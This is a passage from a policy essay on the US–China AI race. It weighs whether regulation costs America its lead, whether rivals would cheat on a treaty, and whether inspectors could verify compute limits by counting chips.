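His evidence on leads comes mostly from Stanford University's AI Index. In January 2024 the best American model scored 9.3 percent higher than the best Chinese one in a popular ranking based on users' preferences. By February 2025 the gap was 1.7 percent. On a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted almost twelve times as much private investment.

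Test scores exaggerate convergence when both models are close to full marks. If one model gets 99 percent right and another gets 97, the gap is only two points, but the second makes three times as many mistakes. The time the follower takes to catch up is a more informative measure. By November 2026 some estimates put the American lead at six to twelve months, according to *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026), a column in a Pakistani newspaper. That is short, but a lead of a given length is a bigger advantage when the technology moves faster. A year's lead means a model four times as capable if capability doubles every six months, and sixteen times as capable if it doubles every three.

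Abiri also makes too much of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that matched a leading OpenAI model in January 2025. DeepSeek reportedly spent about $6 million on training, compared with roughly $100 million for its American competitors, though Abiri concedes that the full cost of development was probably much higher. He takes DeepSeek's success as proof that clever engineering can overcome chip controls, but the company used H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market and sold there legally. American officials also accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. To the extent that Chinese companies advance this way, an American slowdown would slow them too, which is a better reply to Bessent than the test scores.

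Abiri's evidence on the burden of regulation comes mainly from other industries. Financial companies in a British scheme for supervised trials won approval 40 percent faster than usual. In the United States, the median time for reviewing a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced fees and deadlines. These cases show that better regulation can speed up approval, but they don't compare regulation with no regulation. He also cites a survey on digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, in which 57 percent of institutional investors named clear rules as the main spur to growth.

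China provides better evidence, because since 2023 it has required security assessments and content checks before companies offer generative AI to the public. An American government that regulated AI would therefore not be doing so alone. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months, though they later approved most leading Chinese models within weeks of receiving standard documents. The example also hurts Abiri's case, because if the American lead is six to twelve months, a six-month delay could use up half or all of it. He could fairly answer that a lead so easily lost is a poor reason to give up safety rules.

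His third point is the strongest. Unregulated development can give criminals and hostile states better tools for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and may eventually produce systems that nobody can control. The break-ins of July 2026 affected organisations outside the companies testing the models, and no rival was involved. A short lead can still bring real security. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and it gave selected defenders access first, which provided a few valuable months of warning.

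In the older cases, whether regulation made a country fall behind its rivals depended on the rule. The United States kept its lead in biotechnology under the recombinant DNA guidelines, while Europe lost much of its research on modified crops. The argument that regulation lets rivals get ahead works against a long one-sided pause, but it is much weaker against a two-week audit.

### Do rivals sign only as equals?

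Mahmood reports that American policymakers want to extend their lead to as much as two years before negotiating with China, hoping that Beijing would then accept a deal quickly for fear of a more lopsided one later. He doubts this would work. He says that every strategic arms agreement between two countries either followed overall parity or came after the weaker side decided it could not win, and that no leading country has ever given up its overall advantage by treaty.

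The Washington naval treaty fits this only partly. Japan accepted a smaller fleet because it could not win a building race, but the United States gave up a lead it was about to gain.

The 1972 freeze left the Soviet Union ahead in missile launchers. Mahmood could reply that American advantages elsewhere made up for this, so the two were equal overall. That reading is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test, because almost any two great powers will look roughly equal if an analyst can choose afterwards which advantages cancel out.

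The Non-Proliferation Treaty was openly unequal, but its two main sponsors were rivals of similar strength, and most of the restrictions fell on other states. Washington and Beijing may find a similar arrangement easier to accept than limits on each other. In August 2026 Bessent was already discussing guardrails to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which neither government wants armed. The Baruch Plan better supports Mahmood's view, since the Soviet Union would not accept controls while only the United States had the bomb.

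Parity therefore helps, but a weaker state may sign an agreement without it if the likely alternative is worse. Those who want to widen the lead before seeking an agreement rely on this. They can also cite the NATO missile deployments that preceded the INF Treaty.

Their plan would delay an agreement for years while the models became more dangerous. If China progressed at half the American pace, the American lead would grow by six months a year, so extending it from 6–12 months to 24 months would take two to three years. If China progressed at three-quarters of the American pace, it would take four to six years. An American government that had reached a two-year lead might also see less reason to bargain.

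### Will rivals cheat?

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, accepts talks with China but advises against signing any agreement. It argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because the number of parameters in a model is a poor measure of what it can do. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning that one party may obey while another cheats in secret.

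Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, another think tank, go further. They predict that China would sign a treaty in order to cheat. In their view, American courts would hold American companies to it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They add that China, being behind, gains from anything that slows the leader. They argue that instead of negotiating, the United States should deny China chips, equipment, software and trained people for as long as it can.

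*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) had made an earlier form of the argument, that states break their promises when their security or prosperity is at stake. Good evidence supports this, including the Soviet anthrax programme and Syria's hidden chemical weapons. The difference between open and closed political systems is also real. An American company that secretly broke a treaty would have to worry about lawsuits, journalists and its own employees, more than a thousand of whom have already signed a public letter.

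The historical examples prove less than these writers suggest. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so it shows what can happen to a treaty without verification. Dodge and Hochberg's other main example is Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles, and they acknowledge that the other powers knew about it and chose not to act. Better inspection would have been possible there, but it would not have helped. The list also leaves out the missiles that the Soviet Union destroyed under the INF Treaty while American inspectors watched.

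Their proposal is also hard to reconcile with their doubts about inspection. They say that computing time is not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", yet they want strict controls on chips, including those already in circulation, and on access through the cloud. To enforce such controls, officials would need to know where the chips are and who is using them. Treaty inspectors would need much of the same information. If nobody can collect it, buyers will evade export controls too.

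### Can inspectors count chips?

Supporters of monitoring hope to track computing hardware roughly as the IAEA tracks uranium. Only a few companies can make the best chips, and large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and power supply. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a possible agreement between the United States and China.

The agreement would set a threshold for the total computation used in a single training run. Either country could exceed it if it declared the run in advance and let the other side monitor it. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly run secretariat would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with chip inventories. If they did not match, it could request a site visit under managed access, as chemical weapons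 inspectors do. The two countries would agree beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

This would only give warning, since neither side would have to stop developing anything. It would also avoid a problem that defeated many earlier schemes. Every run above the threshold would have to be declared, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not need to decide whether a model was civilian or military. The planners of 1946 dealt with uranium mines the same way.

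A rough calculation shows how precise the counting would need to be. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. One chip performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a run at the threshold would take about 32,000 chips for that long. If a country has a million such chips and inspectors cannot account for 3 percent of them, the 30,000 missing chips could be almost enough for a secret run every three months.

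Chips are easier to audit than plutonium in one respect, because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, like fuel bundles at a power station, and they don't cling to the inside of pipes. But the number of chips needed to train a given model would fall as methods improved. If the computation required halved every year, a run that took 32,000 chips would take 4,000 after three years. The threshold would have to fall too, and inspectors would have to cover many more ordinary data centres. They would also need to watch for runs split between several sites or hosted in a third country. Daley acknowledges that a working system would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services.

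McBride and Thierer think that monitoring would require deep access to models, data and code, and that no company or government would grant it. As a partial answer, engineers are working on chips that could use cryptography to confirm how much computation they had done without revealing the details of the training. A rival would still learn from the declaration when a large new model was coming and how much computing power was behind it.

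Daley argues that these difficulties make one another worse. Records that provide more assurance also reveal more secrets. If a country reveals less, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can demand more access. Better AI tools would find more violations in the same records but would also extract more secrets. He compares this with the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year, in which each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept.

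The evidence on China's chip supply makes monitoring look more feasible for now. Mahmood puts Chinese production of AI computing power at about 4 percent of American production and says that most of what China uses comes from smuggled or remotely rented American chips. He gives no source for either claim, so the figure is only a rough guide. Bessent gave a similar account in November, saying that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, and that they were probably many years behind. He had reason to say so as an official defending the controls, and low orders could also mean that Beijing was telling companies to buy Chinese chips.

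A government can count chips most easily when they come from a few suppliers who keep sales records, or when they sit in a foreign data centre whose owner knows the customer. Smuggled chips appear in nobody's records, and outsiders would have to estimate the output of Chinese factories. The export controls may slow China's progress, but they also make a later inventory harder by pushing China towards smuggling and domestic production. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold over the key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. If so, an agreement that relies on suppliers' records would have to come well before China can supply itself.

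### How AI differs from the earlier cases

A navy could meet its obligations under the Washington treaty by sinking a battleship, but a trained model is a file, and nobody can take it back once its owner has published it. Chinese companies routinely publish their models, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Somebody leaked Meta's LLaMA in March 2023. Encryption software is the nearest precedent, and export controls on it failed. The comparison is imperfect because a home computer could run strong encryption, while a frontier model needs expensive chips to serve many users.

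Private companies also own the most advanced models, whereas governments owned the battleships and the missiles. Washington would therefore need a law binding the companies before it could bargain over their models. The companies might welcome such a law. Anthropic has asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" to coordinate the pace of development. Legality matters because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing among themselves to slow down. Chemical manufacturers helped design their own inspections in the 1980s and 1990s, but they were not competing to develop a product that might transform the whole industry.

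AI is changing quickly compared with the timetables in old treaties. The naval treaty's two years' notice was reassuring when a battleship took years to build, but two years is two to four times the present American lead in AI. An agreement with that notice period would protect the other side only if the limits held until the notice expired, because a party that cheated could gain more than the whole of today's lead before it was free to leave.

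The greatest uncertainty is whether a lead could become permanent. AI models already help to build their successors, and if that process speeds up enough, the leading country might move permanently out of reach. Cooperation in a repeated game would then break down, because the threat of later punishment would not deter a country that could cheat and keep its lead. Daley draws a similar conclusion about monitoring, arguing that a leader that expects a decisive advantage has no reason to give warning of its next step, even if the country behind would welcome it. His agreement makes sense only while both sides think that a small lead will not last.

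Rival governments may also come to fear the technology itself. The Center for American Progress suggests that Chinese leaders worry less about their own companies than about an American one rushing out a model it can't control. A system that caused chaos across China would threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, so Beijing has a selfish reason to care about the safety of American models. If both governments believed that the winner of the race might lose control of what it had built, each would prefer joint restraint to winning. The contest would then be a stag hunt, and verification would mainly have to reassure each side that the other was holding back. Bessent treats it as a prisoner's dilemma when he says the Chinese won't pause. A shared definition of the danger might change his mind, but the September talks didn't produce one.
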